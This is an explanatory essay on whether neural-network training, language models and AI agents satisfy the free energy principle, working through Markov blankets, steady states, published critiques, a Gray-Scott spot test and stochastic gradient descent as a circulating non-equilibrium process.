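# Do trained neural networks and AI agents fit the free energy principle?

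## What the free energy principle says about things that persist

The free energy principle is the claim that any system that persists and has a boundary between itself and its surroundings can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. He and others later extended it to cells, whole organisms, and eventually nearly anything with an inside and an outside. Some researchers now build AI based on the principle. The AI that most people use was not designed with it in mind, so whether that AI fits the description anyway is a separate question. That AI includes the language models behind chatbots, reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from a reward signal), and the software built around both.

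The early argument for the principle was roughly that a system that failed to minimize free energy would fall apart, and organisms do not fall apart, so they must minimize free energy. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, found this somewhat tautological and turned it around, so that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". The word "appear" is important. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics, which experiments cannot refute and which does not teach anyone how to throw a ball. Experiments can refute only particular models built using the free energy principle. To decide whether a language model fits the principle, we therefore have to ask first whether it meets a definition, and then whether anything interesting follows if it does.

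### States, surprisal and the steady state

A system's state is a complete list of the values that matter at one moment. For a gas, these are the position and momentum of every particle. The mathematics starts from a system whose state is changed by a regular push that depends on the current state, and by random jostling.

Suppose such a system runs for a long time while someone records how often it visits each state. If the probability of finding the system in each state stops changing over time, the system has reached a steady state. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) points out that the system itself may keep moving forever, since only the probabilities have to stay constant. The small set of states in which a system of a given kind is usually found are its characteristic states. A human body temperature near 37 °C is a common example. Surprisal measures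 how atypical a state is, whether or not anyone feels surprised. It is the negative logarithm of the state's probability, −ln p(x), so it is high for states in which the system is rarely found.

A single temperature, pulled towards 37 °C and jostled by noise, shows how these pieces fit together:

dx = −(x − 37) dt + √0.5 dW

Here x is the temperature in degrees, t is time in hours, and dW is a small random change. The first term is a pull towards 37 °C, which cools the system at 3 degrees an hour at 40 °C and is zero at 37 °C. The second term makes the temperature fluctuate randomly. In the long run the two balance, and the temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37. Its variance is the noise strength, 0.5, divided by twice the strength of the pull, which gives 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees. The surprisal of a temperature x is then 2(x − 37)² plus a constant. At 38 °C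 it is 2 nats higher than at 37 °C (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). At 40 °C it is 18 nats higher, so a reading near 40 is about 66 million times less likely than a reading near 37.

The slope of that surprisal is 4(x − 37). Multiplying it by half the noise strength, 0.25, gives x − 37, and putting a minus sign in front gives the pull in the original equation. One can therefore describe the temperature as sliding downhill on its own surprisal, which is accurate but adds nothing to the equation. Much of the free energy principle consists of redescribing more complicated systems in this way.

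In the general case there is a second kind of motion. Friston and colleagues write the regular push, leaving aside a correction term, as

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x)

where ℑ is the surprisal, ∇ℑ its slope in every direction, and Γ half the noise strength. The Γ part goes downhill, as in the example. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that swapping its rows and columns flips its sign, and it produces a flow that circulates along the contours of equal surprisal, like water going round a basin. With one variable, Q is a single number equal to its own negative, so it is zero. The temperature example has no circulating flow and is therefore an equilibrium: a recording of it played backwards would have the same statistics as one played forwards.

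Living things are instead in a non-equilibrium steady state, a steady state with persistent circulating flows, which in a physical system need a constant supply of energy. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, compare it to a phenotype, a recognizable pattern that lasts for a while, and give convection cells in a heated fluid as a non-living example. A real body burns food to stay at 37 °C, and a fair model of one would need further variables for metabolism, blood flow and sweat. Circulation along the contours of the bell curve leaves the curve unchanged, so a record of how often a system visits each state does not reveal whether energy is flowing through it.

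### The boundary

The temperature described so far has no inside or outside. The free energy principle separates the two with a Markov blanket, a term from statistics for the boundary variables that, once known, make a system's inside and outside statistically independent. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) illustrates this with vision. The position of an object is an external state, the light pattern on the retina is part of the blanket, and activity in the visual cortex is internal. The object's position and the cortical activity are strongly correlated, but only through the retina.

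The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In the usual definition, the inside does not directly influence the sensory states, and the outside does not directly influence the active states. For a single cell, Friston's 2013 paper treats the surface membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it, which move the membrane, as active. According to the same paper, a candle flame has no blanket, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

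This boundary is a pattern of dependence among variables, and it need not be a surface in space, as Ramstead and colleagues stress. Software could therefore have one, but so could systems that seem much less promising. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two pendulum clocks hanging from one movable beam. The clocks affect each other only by shaking the beam, so the beam is a blanket between them. They fall into step, and an observer could then work out the motion of one from the motion of the other. In that sense, each clock carries information about the other, even though the blanket separates them.

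### Variational free energy

Anything behind a boundary has to be inferred from what arrives at the boundary. Let o stand for an observation and s for its hidden cause. A probabilistic model gives each combination a probability p(s, o), and from this one could in principle compute two things: the surprisal of the observation, −ln p(o), and the correct probabilities of the causes given the observation, p(s|o). Both require a sum over every possible cause, which is hopeless when the causes are many. The way round it is to start with a guess q(s) about the causes and improve it. Variational free energy scores the guess:

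F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(s)/p(s|o)) under the guess q(s). It measures how far the guess is from the correct answer, p(s|o). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal. Because p(s|o) times p(o) equals p(s, o), F is also the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s, o) under the guess, and this form doesn't contain the two intractable quantities, p(s|o) and p(o).

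Suppose one patient in ten has an infection, and a thermometer reads high for 90% of infected patients and 10% of the rest. A high reading then has probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and a surprisal of 1.71 nats. A nurse who ignores the reading and keeps the one-in-ten guess has a free energy of 2.08 nats. Given the reading, the correct probability of infection is one half, and adopting it lowers the free energy to 1.71 nats. This equals the surprisal, which is the lower bound, so changing the guess can't reduce the free energy further. To do that, the nurse would have to change the reading, perhaps with a drug that lowers the fever. Kirchhoff and colleagues likewise distinguish perception, which improves the guess, from action, which changes what there is to observe. Active inference is a way of modelling or building agents in which both serve to reduce free energy.

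Friston and colleagues say explicitly that this quantity is not the free energy of thermodynamics, which measures energy available for work. The entropy in their formula measures how spread out a guess about the outside world is. Minimizing free energy tends to increase that spread, while usually reducing the disorder of the system's own internal states.

The last step connects the guess to the physics by using the steady-state probabilities of the outside and the system's own states together as the model p. Each state of the blanket has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over outside states. Friston and colleagues stipulate that the internal state encodes that distribution. The guess is then correct by definition, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprisal. A system that moves toward lower surprisal therefore also moves toward lower free energy. Researchers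 disagree about how many real systems satisfy the conditions for this.

### Three things people mean by "minimizes free energy"

On the weak reading, a system minimizes free energy if someone can correctly describe it that way. Most technical statements of the principle claim no more. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) says that a thing at a non-equilibrium steady state "can be construed as" performing an elementary kind of inference, and Ramstead and colleagues write of systems that "look as if" they do. The pendulum clocks fit this reading. Watt governors, the spinning-ball devices that regulate steam engines, also fit it according to *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022), which adds, "However, this is only a description." *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* questions whether such descriptions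 are useful. It argues that a thermostat, a metal coil that bends with temperature and switches on a heater, is easier to understand as plain feedback control.

The strong reading is that the system's own activity keeps it in existence. *Answering Schrödinger's question* comes close to this reading when it presents organisms as maintaining their integrity by actively reducing the disorder of their states. The temperature example shows how the two readings differ. A sealed glass of water in a large bath held at about 37 °C could obey the equation for x, and so, roughly, could a human body in a cool room. The equation doesn't distinguish between them. Both have the same surprisal, and both recover from 40 °C at the same rate, with the expected excess shrinking from 3 degrees to 1.1 in an hour. But the water stays warm only because of the bath. Without it, the water would cool to room temperature,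 whereas a body that starts to cool burns more fuel and shivers.

Kirchhoff and colleagues make a related distinction between "mere" active inference, as in the clocks, and "adaptive" active inference, in which a system models the results of its actions and chooses among them by expected free energy, a score for plans. This is close to the strong reading but not quite the same, since a chess program also looks ahead and chooses among actions, yet it goes on existing whether it wins or loses. Kiverstein and colleagues ask for more. Their autonomous system is made up of processes that keep one another going, and it is precarious, meaning that the whole would break down if they stopped. Some critics doubt that the principle can capture this. The philosopher Kathryn Nave, whose book is the subject of MIT Learn's *A Drive to Survive* (2026), argues that the principle cannot explain living things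 because living things are inherently unstable. If Nave is right, a system could fit the weak reading perfectly and still have little in common with an organism.

In the third meaning, free energy is a loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. A programmer may choose it for that purpose, and the choice has nothing to do with persistence. Ramstead and colleagues note that negative free energy is called the evidence lower bound in machine learning. Variational autoencoders, a common kind of network for compressing and generating images, are trained on it. Their surprisal measures how improbable an image is under a model p that the programmer supplies, whereas surprisal in the free energy principle measures how rarely the system itself is in a given state. The two are also easy to confuse in language models, because their basic training reduces the average surprisal of the next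 word. A low score means that the model predicts text well, but not necessarily that it has characteristic states, and the program would keep running even if the score were terrible.

### Which system, and what to ask of it

The question "Does a language model minimize free energy?" is ambiguous because "language model" can refer to several things, each with its own variables and rate of change.

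- The weights during training. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts them using small random batches of data, so they move under a pull and a jostling, rather like the temperature.
- The frozen weights of the finished model, which no longer change while it is in use.
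- One run of the model, in which a text goes in, the network computes a set of intermediate numbers, and probabilities for the next word or word-piece come out.
- A conversation. The text grows as user and model add to it, and every new run of the model takes in the text so far.
- A reinforcement-learning policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, together with the game, simulation or robot body in which it acts.
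- An agent with a scaffold. The scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and repeated calls, so that it can act over hours or days.
- The computer underneath, with its chips, power supply and cooling, which is a physical object whatever program it happens to run.

Three questions apply to each of these. The first is whether it has characteristic states. Mere lack of change is a poor sort of yes, since a file on a disk stays the same without any pull or jostling, and the idea of a steady state was meant for things that get pushed around and still end up in familiar territory. (One version of the mathematics, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, set out, works with the probabilities of whole paths and does without a steady state.)

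The next test is whether the candidate has a boundary of sensory and active states. Its inputs and outputs are the obvious choices for these states, but the definition also requires that nothing pass between inside and outside by another route. A candidate may also have sensory states but no active states, and the path version of the theory calls such particles "inert".

Yes to both questions would make the weak reading at least plausible. The strong reading also depends on whether the candidate's own activity restores its characteristic states after a disturbance. Theorists of the principle increasingly treat this self-maintenance as central. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, 2025) calls resilience "the condition under which things exist at all". Testing for it requires disturbing the system and then finding out what brings it back. If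 an AI agent crashes and an engineer restarts it, something outside the agent has restored it, as the bath does for the glass of water.

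## When the mathematics of the principle applies

The steady-state version of the free energy principle, which much of the literature used until about 2022, requires four assumptions and a restriction on circulating flows. A system can meet some of these requirements and fail the others. Having a boundary and a steady state is not enough to describe a system's physics as inference.

### The steady-state version

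The mathematics starts from random dynamics like those of the temperature in the earlier example. The noise must be Gaussian, memoryless and independent across variables. The boundary also restricts which states can push which others. Let η stand for the external states, μ for the internal states, s for the sensory states and a for the active states (s no longer means a hidden cause). The pushes on η and s may depend only on η, s and a, and the pushes on a and μ may depend only on s, a and μ. Internal and external states therefore never push each other directly.

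The second assumption is a steady-state density, a set of probabilities for the system's states that does not change over time. It has to cover the environment as well, so for a chatbot, the users' behaviour would also have to settle into fixed statistics. If the density exists, one can write the push as f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ, where Q is the circulating part and Γ is the downhill part. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the early derivations treat Q and Γ as constants. This is safe for linear systems, but in nonlinear systems both can vary from state to state.

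Third, this density must have a Markov blanket. With b for s and a together, the condition is

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

This is a condition on the statistics of a single moment, and the condition on the wiring does not guarantee it.

The restriction on circulating flows concerns Q, which has an entry for every pair of variables. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston's long statement of the theory, rules out circulating flow between internal and external states, and more generally between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) show that without this restriction, the average push includes extra terms from the slope of surprisal in other directions, so it no longer simply points down the slope of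 the free energy.

The last assumption is that internal states map to beliefs, so that the most likely internal state encodes a probability distribution over external states. This requires that no internal state correspond to two different distributions. Under these assumptions, the average flow of the internal and active states lowers free energy, apart from any part of the flow that circulates.

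### A boundary that fails

Three variables in a row are enough to show that good wiring does not make a blanket. Suppose η drives b, b drives μ, and nothing runs back:

dη = −η dt + √2 dW₁

db = (η − b) dt + √2 dW₂

dμ = (b − μ) dt + √2 dW₃

All decay rates, couplings and diffusion constants are 1. (A diffusion constant is half the noise strength, which is why √2 appears.) The outside and the inside do not interact directly.

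In the steady state each covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, has stopped changing, so whatever feeds it balances whatever drains it. The variance of η is 1. It feeds the covariance of η with b, which drains at rate 2 and so settles at 0.5. That feeds the covariance of η with μ, which settles at 0.25. The variance of b is 1.5, and the covariance of b with μ is (1.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.875. All these distributions are bell curves, so conditioning on b means subtracting the part of the covariance that b accounts for:

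cov(η, μ | b) = 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.875/1.5 ≈ −0.042

If b were a Markov blanket, μ and η would be independent given the present value of b. They remain dependent because μ partly reflects b's past values, which b's present value does not record. Suppose b is at zero now and η is high. The high η has probably been pushing b upwards, so b was probably lower a moment ago, and μ is still responding to that lower value.

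The failure is small, a correlation of about −0.04. If both couplings are half as strong, the leftover covariance shrinks to −0.003, and if they are twice as strong, it grows to −0.33. So a weakly coupled system can easily appear to have a blanket. The chain also has a map from inside to outside. Given b, the most likely η is 0.33b and the most likely μ is 0.58b, so one can calculate either from the other. Aguilera and colleagues point out that many linear systems have such a map whether or not they have a blanket.

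If the influence runs both ways, couplings of 1 would make the three variables grow without limit, so this example uses 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The variance of b becomes 2, its covariance with either neighbour is 1, and the covariance of η with μ is 0.5. Conditioning on b gives 0.5 − 1 × 1/2 = 0, so b is a perfect blanket, even though η and μ are more closely related than before. This follows from the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and covariances. A system with bell-curve statistics has a blanket exactly when the entry linking η and μ in that inverse is zero. With symmetric couplings and equal noise, the inverse is the table of couplings with its sign changed and a different scale, so two variables with no direct coupling also have a zero entry in the inverse.

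But the symmetric chain is in equilibrium, and the principle is meant above all for things that are not.

Signals in many neural networks also run one way, from input to output. For a single run on a fixed input, a middle layer is a blanket between the earlier and later layers, provided no connection skips it. This no longer holds when the network runs continuously on changing input and all its layers are compared at the same instant, because the later layers still hold information about past inputs that the middle layer has already lost, as μ does in the chain.

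### Histories instead of states

The one-way chain does have a blanket if we condition on the whole history of b. Given that history, μ varies only with its own noise, which provides no further information about η.

The path version of the principle works with a system's trajectories. Friston and colleagues assign each trajectory a surprisal, which is high when noise must push the system far from where its deterministic dynamics would take it. The most likely trajectory is the one without any noise. They do not assume a steady state, so in principle the theory can cover a system that is growing or moving toward a different state.

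It still assumes quite a lot. The wiring condition stays. The push must keep the same form over the period in question. The noise must be Gaussian and independent across the four groups of states, though it is now smooth instead of memoryless. Different histories of the boundary must also produce different most likely histories inside, or the inside could not encode beliefs about the outside. For linear systems the conditions for this are known. For nonlinear ones, Friston and colleagues argue that many maps between spaces of paths have the required property, which makes it plausible without establishing it for any particular system. And the theorem is about most likely paths. A single noisy run need not follow one, unless the system is so large that the noise nearly averages out. (They classify "particles" partly on this basis, as conservative or dissipative, and also as active or inert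 and ordinary or strange.)

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, state that a system with a blanket over paths does not generally have one in its steady state. The two versions can therefore give different results for the same system, as they do for the chain. In the path version, the blanket follows almost directly from the wiring and the independent noise, which makes this version much easier to satisfy and so less informative. A program that exchanged data with the world through one fixed channel, and whose noise was independent of the world's, would have a path blanket however uninteresting its behaviour.

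### Critiques and replies

Biehl and colleagues went through Friston's 2013 argument line by line and showed that neither the wiring condition nor the existence of a blanket implies the other. They gave a four-variable linear system that satisfies the wiring condition but has no blanket, and another that has a blanket in its steady state despite weak direct links between inside and outside.

They then granted both conditions and found that the central lemma still fails. According to the lemma, one can rewrite the pushes using the free energy of a belief that the internal states alone encode. In some systems no such belief exists, and in others it can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. The mistake in the 2013 argument was to infer that the divergence between the two beliefs is at its minimum of zero because its slope is zero. The slope can also be zero where the divergence is larger.

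Friston and colleagues replied to these observations that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They said the principle applies only where a blanket arises together with sparse wiring, and conceded that early papers had not made this explicit. They also specified which circulating flows the blanket excludes. Later versions of the principle assign the belief to the most likely internal state for a given boundary state, instead of to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this proposal, but they object that the most likely internal state is a function of the boundary state. This makes it unclear why the belief should be assigned to the inside. If the blanket holds, the inside also cannot predict the outside better than the boundary does.

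The reply saves the theorem by restricting the systems it covers, and Aguilera and colleagues tried to find out how severe the restriction is. They studied linear systems with weak couplings, the easiest case. In these systems, the remaining coupling between internal and external states depends mainly on boundary states that act on both. An ordinary sensorimotor loop has such boundary states, so it has no Markov blanket unless terms happen to cancel. Removing the circulating flows between groups of states is harder still, because it requires symmetric couplings, where each group affects another exactly as strongly as the other affects it, and animals don't interact with their surroundings that way.

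Their other objection would apply even to a system that passed. The free energy slope gives the average push across all the times the boundary is in a given state. It does not give the movement of the average state over time, because that depends on how the system got there. When they simulated both, the trajectory built from the average push followed a random walk, but the real one did not. They compare the claim to saying that a population maximizes fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one organism will do next.

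Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that wiring alone does not guarantee a blanket. For systems with bell-curve statistics and the restricted flows, they derive the exact condition:

Q_ηs H_sμ = 0

Q_ηs describes the circulating flow between external and sensory states. H_sμ comes from the curvature of surprisal and is zero when sensory and internal states are independent given everything else. In a system with very many variables that interact only with their neighbours, both would be mostly zeros, and their product would usually be zero. Heins and Da Costa therefore expect blankets in large, locally connected systems, such as cells or groups of animals, though they add that this depends on assumptions about real systems. The argument also seems to assume part of its conclusion, since a table H that is mostly zeros already means that most pairs of variables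 are conditionally independent. Locality is also a poor assumption for many artificial networks, because every unit in a dense layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) respond to the objection about averages. They accept that the critics found a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most likely state, but say the critics misread where surprisal and free energy have their minima. They also credit the critique with improving understanding of the principle's scope.

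Heins then tested nonlinear systems with some of the critics in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). They started with two coupled Lorenz systems, which are sets of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. Earlier work had found a blanket there after replacing the true distribution with a bell curve. They simulated 10 million trajectories without that approximation and found that inside and outside remained dependent even when the boundary was known. Their measure was conditional mutual information, the information that inside and outside carry about each other once the boundary is known, which is zero only for a true blanket.

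Their second system was a sparsely wired network of six on–off units. The conditional mutual information was exactly zero when the couplings were symmetric but positive when they were asymmetric, and it tended to grow the further the network was from equilibrium. A network of six units can't establish what happens in very large systems, but the trend counts against the free energy principle, which is meant to describe things that live far from equilibrium.

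Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). In statistics, modellers use a Markov blanket to identify which variables in a probabilistic model they can ignore when estimating another. The literature on the free energy principle often treats it as a real boundary between an organism and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics of the statistical tool does not establish that such a boundary exists, and that the blanket a modeller finds depends on which variables they chose to include.

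Beck and Ramstead respond to this critique explicitly and concede a good deal. They agree that a blanket shows only one possible way of dividing a system in two, and that almost any system has far too many blankets. They choose among them by parsimony, a principle from outside the theory, under which a good division makes the behaviour of the whole system simpler to describe. They deny that the resulting objects must have metaphysical significance. This position is sensible, but it treats a blanket much more as a modeller's tool than as a real boundary.

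### Boundaries that move

Beck and Ramstead account for the candle flame, which Friston said in his 2013 paper had no blanket, by letting the boundary move. A flame burning along a fuse keeps changing the material it consists of, so no fixed set of particles can be its boundary. Their algorithm labels every small element of a system at every moment as inside, boundary or environment. An element may not pass from inside to environment without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm also fits a few summary variables for each group and looks for the labels and variables that together describe the data most compactly.

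The new algorithm was tested on four simulations. In Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, an older method with fixed labels always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as its environment, with the boundary appearing only briefly at each collision. After training on 200 simulated burning fuses, it labelled the flame as a moving object, and when one flame went out, the object disappeared. It also divided the path of a single Lorenz system into two regimes with a boundary between them. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, it distinguished different stages of a membrane and a nucleus.

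The labels mostly match what a person would see, although some runs gave less sensible answers and Beck and Ramstead kept the run with the best statistical score. Their simplified linear version cannot reliably predict what a system will do next. In the fuse example, the flame's position showed up mainly in the summary variable for the environment and hardly at all in the variable for the inside, which gives little support to the idea that the inside tracks the outside. More importantly, the algorithm assumes a blanket and finds the best description that has one, so its success does not test whether the system really has a blanket.

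### A test on spots that reproduce

Pearson (2026) runs such a test in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* and knows of no earlier direct test on interacting structures that reproduce. The Gray–Scott model simulates two chemicals that diffuse across a surface. The substrate flows in steadily, and the activator consumes it to make more of itself. With the right settings, the chemicals form spots that grow, split in two, compete for substrate and die. The spots look like good candidates for having a Markov blanket because they persist, have edges, and interact only through short-range diffusion.

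Pearson ran the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points and located the spots in each snapshot. One long run gave 96,315 observations of individual spots, and 2,500 shorter runs served as checks. For each spot, he took the average activator concentration in its core as the inside and the average in a ring just beyond its edge as the outside. The proposed blanket was the net flow of each chemical across the edge. If these flows formed a blanket, the core and ring concentrations would be independent among spots with the same flows.

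They were not. By a linear measure, taking account of the flows removed only about 38% of the shared variance between core and ring. Conditional mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, went up:

| What one conditions on | Remaining dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flows across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

The dependence increased because a diffusive flow is determined by the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Someone who knows the difference between two numbers can work out the second from the first, even if the numbers are otherwise unrelated. Conditioning on the flow therefore makes the inside and outside dependent on each other. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge avoids this problem, but it removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

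A much thicker boundary did work. Pearson summarized a band of the surrounding field, extending about one spot radius outwards, and measured the dependence between the core and the field beyond the band. This dependence fell from 0.173 nats with the flows alone to at most 0.005. He then drew disks of the same size where there was no spot. Those disks had blankets too, and needed a band of only 16 grid points, compared with 24 for the spots. This fits Heins and Da Costa's expectation about local interactions, but it also means that the thick blanket results from the chemistry of the whole surface and does not identify the spots as distinct things.

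Pearson also fitted a probabilistic model to the spots and calculated their variational free energy. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose before a spot split and fell afterwards. A crude measure of how far a spot's profile departed from the average followed almost the same curve (correlation 0.93). The equations that generate the spots contain nothing that calculates a belief, so a free energy curve with the expected shape is not evidence of inference.

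The test covers only one model with one group of settings, compares inside and outside at a single instant, and uses simulations without noise, whereas the steady-state theory assumes noise. It therefore does not refute the path version, but it is evidence against the idea that anything with an edge and short-range interactions will have a blanket at that edge.

### What a test on an AI system would have to measure

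The same design could be used on an AI system, with some changes. The experimenter would have to choose which variables are inside, outside and on the boundary before looking at the results, since otherwise they could keep redrawing the boundary until one passed the test. Recording only the inputs and outputs would not be enough, because the test is whether the inside and the outside are still related once the inputs and outputs are known.

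Large networks have too many internal variables for a direct estimate, so the experimenter would need to summarize them, as Pearson did. Summarizing cannot create a dependence if the summaries are chosen independently of the data, so a clearly positive result would show that the boundary fails. But it can hide a dependence, so a result near zero might only mean that the summaries were poor.

The system's internal states must also be able to vary when its input is fixed. In a frozen network that runs without random sampling, the input text completely determines the internal activity. Conditioning on the full text then automatically makes that activity independent of everything outside the network, so any deterministic program would pass the test. An informative experiment would use a system whose states vary in other ways, such as the weights of a network during training, which are subject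 to noise and perhaps circulating flows, or an agent whose memory persists across inputs.

To test the steady-state version, an experimenter would need many independent runs and evidence that the joint statistics of system and environment had stopped changing. To test the path version, they would have to condition on the boundary's history as well as its present state. To interpret either version as inference, they would also need to check whether different conditions outside the boundary reliably go with different typical states inside it.

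The most useful control, suggested by Pearson's empty disks, is to repeat the measurement with an arbitrary boundary, such as one around a random half of the network's units or half of the agent's memory files. If the arbitrary boundary did as well as the natural one, we would learn little from the blanket about the model or agent as a thing in its own right.

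## What measurements of training show

A language model's weights during training are the part of it that most resembles the systems the free energy principle describes. Training moves the weights toward lower loss, and the random choice of data adds noise. Several researchers have concluded that training ends in a non-equilibrium steady state. That is true of some simple models of training, and small networks show some of the expected signs after very long runs. But ordinary training usually stops before all the weights could settle into such a state. The free energy in this research also concerns only weights and training loss. It doesn't involve a boundary between a system and its surroundings, or beliefs about what is outside that boundary.

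### Stochastic gradient descent as a physical process

At each step, stochastic gradient descent picks a random batch of training examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

new w = w − η g(w)

Here w is the list of weights, η is the learning rate, and g is the gradient, the slope of the batch's loss in every direction. The batch's gradient equals the gradient for the whole dataset plus an error that differs from batch to batch. If the steps are small, one can treat the process as continuous:

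dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2D) dW, with D = ηC/2b

L is the loss over the whole dataset, b is the number of examples in a batch, and C measures how much the gradients of single examples vary and how they vary together. D corresponds to Γ in the general equation. A higher learning rate η or a smaller batch adds more random noise to the updates, so *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats η/b as an effective temperature.

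The continuous equation is an approximation that assumes a small learning rate, and researchers still disagree about whether the noise is Gaussian. Very large gradients occur more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts. In language models, this may simply be because some words are much more common than others. The noise may also be correlated from one step to the next. Many training programs go through the whole shuffled dataset before reshuffling it, and *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) points out that the next batch then depends on which examples the program has already used.

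A more serious difficulty for the free energy principle is that its steady-state version requires independent noise, but the noise in the weights is correlated because their errors all come from the same batch. Switching to new variables could make the noise independent, but each variable would be a mixture of many weights, so any boundary would have to separate mixtures rather than individual weights.

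If thousands of copies of one network train on the same data with different random batches, the probability current at a point in the space of weights is the net flow of copies through it. At equilibrium, as many copies move from any region A to any region B as from B to A. This condition is called detailed balance, and it means the currents are zero everywhere. In a non-equilibrium steady state, the number of copies in each region also stays constant, but the copies travel round in a loop, so there is no detailed balance.

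### Two weights that circulate

Suppose a network has only two weights and is close to a minimum of the loss, which we can place at zero. The curvature matrix H and the noise matrix D are

H = [[1, 0], [0, 3]]  D = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The loss pulls the second weight back three times as strongly as it pulls the first, and neither weight affects the pull on the other. The weights are related only through the noise, because a batch that pushes one up tends to push the other up too.

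In the steady state, what the noise adds to each covariance must equal what the pull removes. The noise adds 2D₁₂ to the covariance of the two weights, for example, and the pull removes (1 + 3)Σ₁₂. Solving for each entry gives

Σ = [[1, 0.25], [0.25, 1/3]]

If the weights were only sliding downhill on their own surprisal, as the temperature was, HΣ would equal D. It does not:

HΣ − D = [[0, −0.25], [0.25, 0]]

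Swapping the rows and columns of the leftover matrix changes its sign. Apart from its sign, the matrix is the Q in the general equation, so the weights circulate.

A batch pushes both weights up together, but the second returns to zero sooner, so for a while only the first is still high. A recording played backwards would show the first weight rising alone and the second catching up. This difference can be measured by multiplying one weight's value by the other's value half a unit of time later. The product averages 0.15 when the first weight is the one measured later, and 0.06 when the second is.

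The circulation is a slight bias in a mostly random motion, so the motion would not look like an orbit. The average flow takes about 13 units of time to go round once, but the pull removes nearly two thirds of any displacement of the first weight within one unit.

Entropy production measures this bias as the average rate at which a recording provides evidence of the direction of time, calculated from how much more probable the recording is forwards than backwards. In this example it is one third of a nat per unit of time. A recording nine units long would give 3 nats on average, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right direction.

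With equal and uncorrelated noise, D = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the covariance becomes [[1, 0], [0, 1/3]], HΣ equals D, and the circulation vanishes. It also vanishes for some unequal noise, such as D = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] or any multiple of H. For a simplified model of training near a minimum, Itin proves that the process is reversible exactly when the curvature and noise matrices, rescaled for the step sizes, give the same product in either order. Circulation in this model therefore requires noise that is misaligned with the curvature.

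Whether this happens in real networks is therefore an empirical question, and there is some reason to expect only weak circulation. Huang and Deng report that in many large networks the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, though they add that this approximation can be poor. To the extent that it holds, it makes the noise very uneven and suppresses the circulation.

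### The claim that training runs in loops

The idea that training ends in a circulating steady state owes much to Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*. Their main theorem concerns ρ, the distribution of weights over many imagined runs. As training goes on, ρ changes so as to reduce

F(ρ) = (average of Φ) − T × (entropy of ρ)

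until it reaches its steady-state form. T is η/2b, and Φ is a function of the weights that generally differs from the training loss.

This is a free energy, and the theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it also applies to many systems other than neural networks. Chaudhari and Soatto define Φ as T times the surprisal of the weights in the steady state. F is then T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the present distribution and the steady one, plus a constant. That divergence never increases in any memoryless random process with a steady state. A large number of warm glasses of water, each obeying the temperature equation, would minimize a free energy in the same sense. The theorem also assumes, without proving, that a given network has a unique steady state.

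Chaudhari and Soatto measured the gradient noise in three small image-recognition networks. Its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so it acted in only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. It looked almost the same after 20%, 40% and 100% of training. The two-weight example shows that such uneven noise isn't enough to imply circulation, although Chaudhari and Soatto took it to be. The low rank also creates a problem for the formulas that use the slope of surprisal. If the noise in the example acted only on the first weight, the second would settle at exactly zero, with zero variance. Any other value would then have infinite surprisal, and the formulas would no longer apply.

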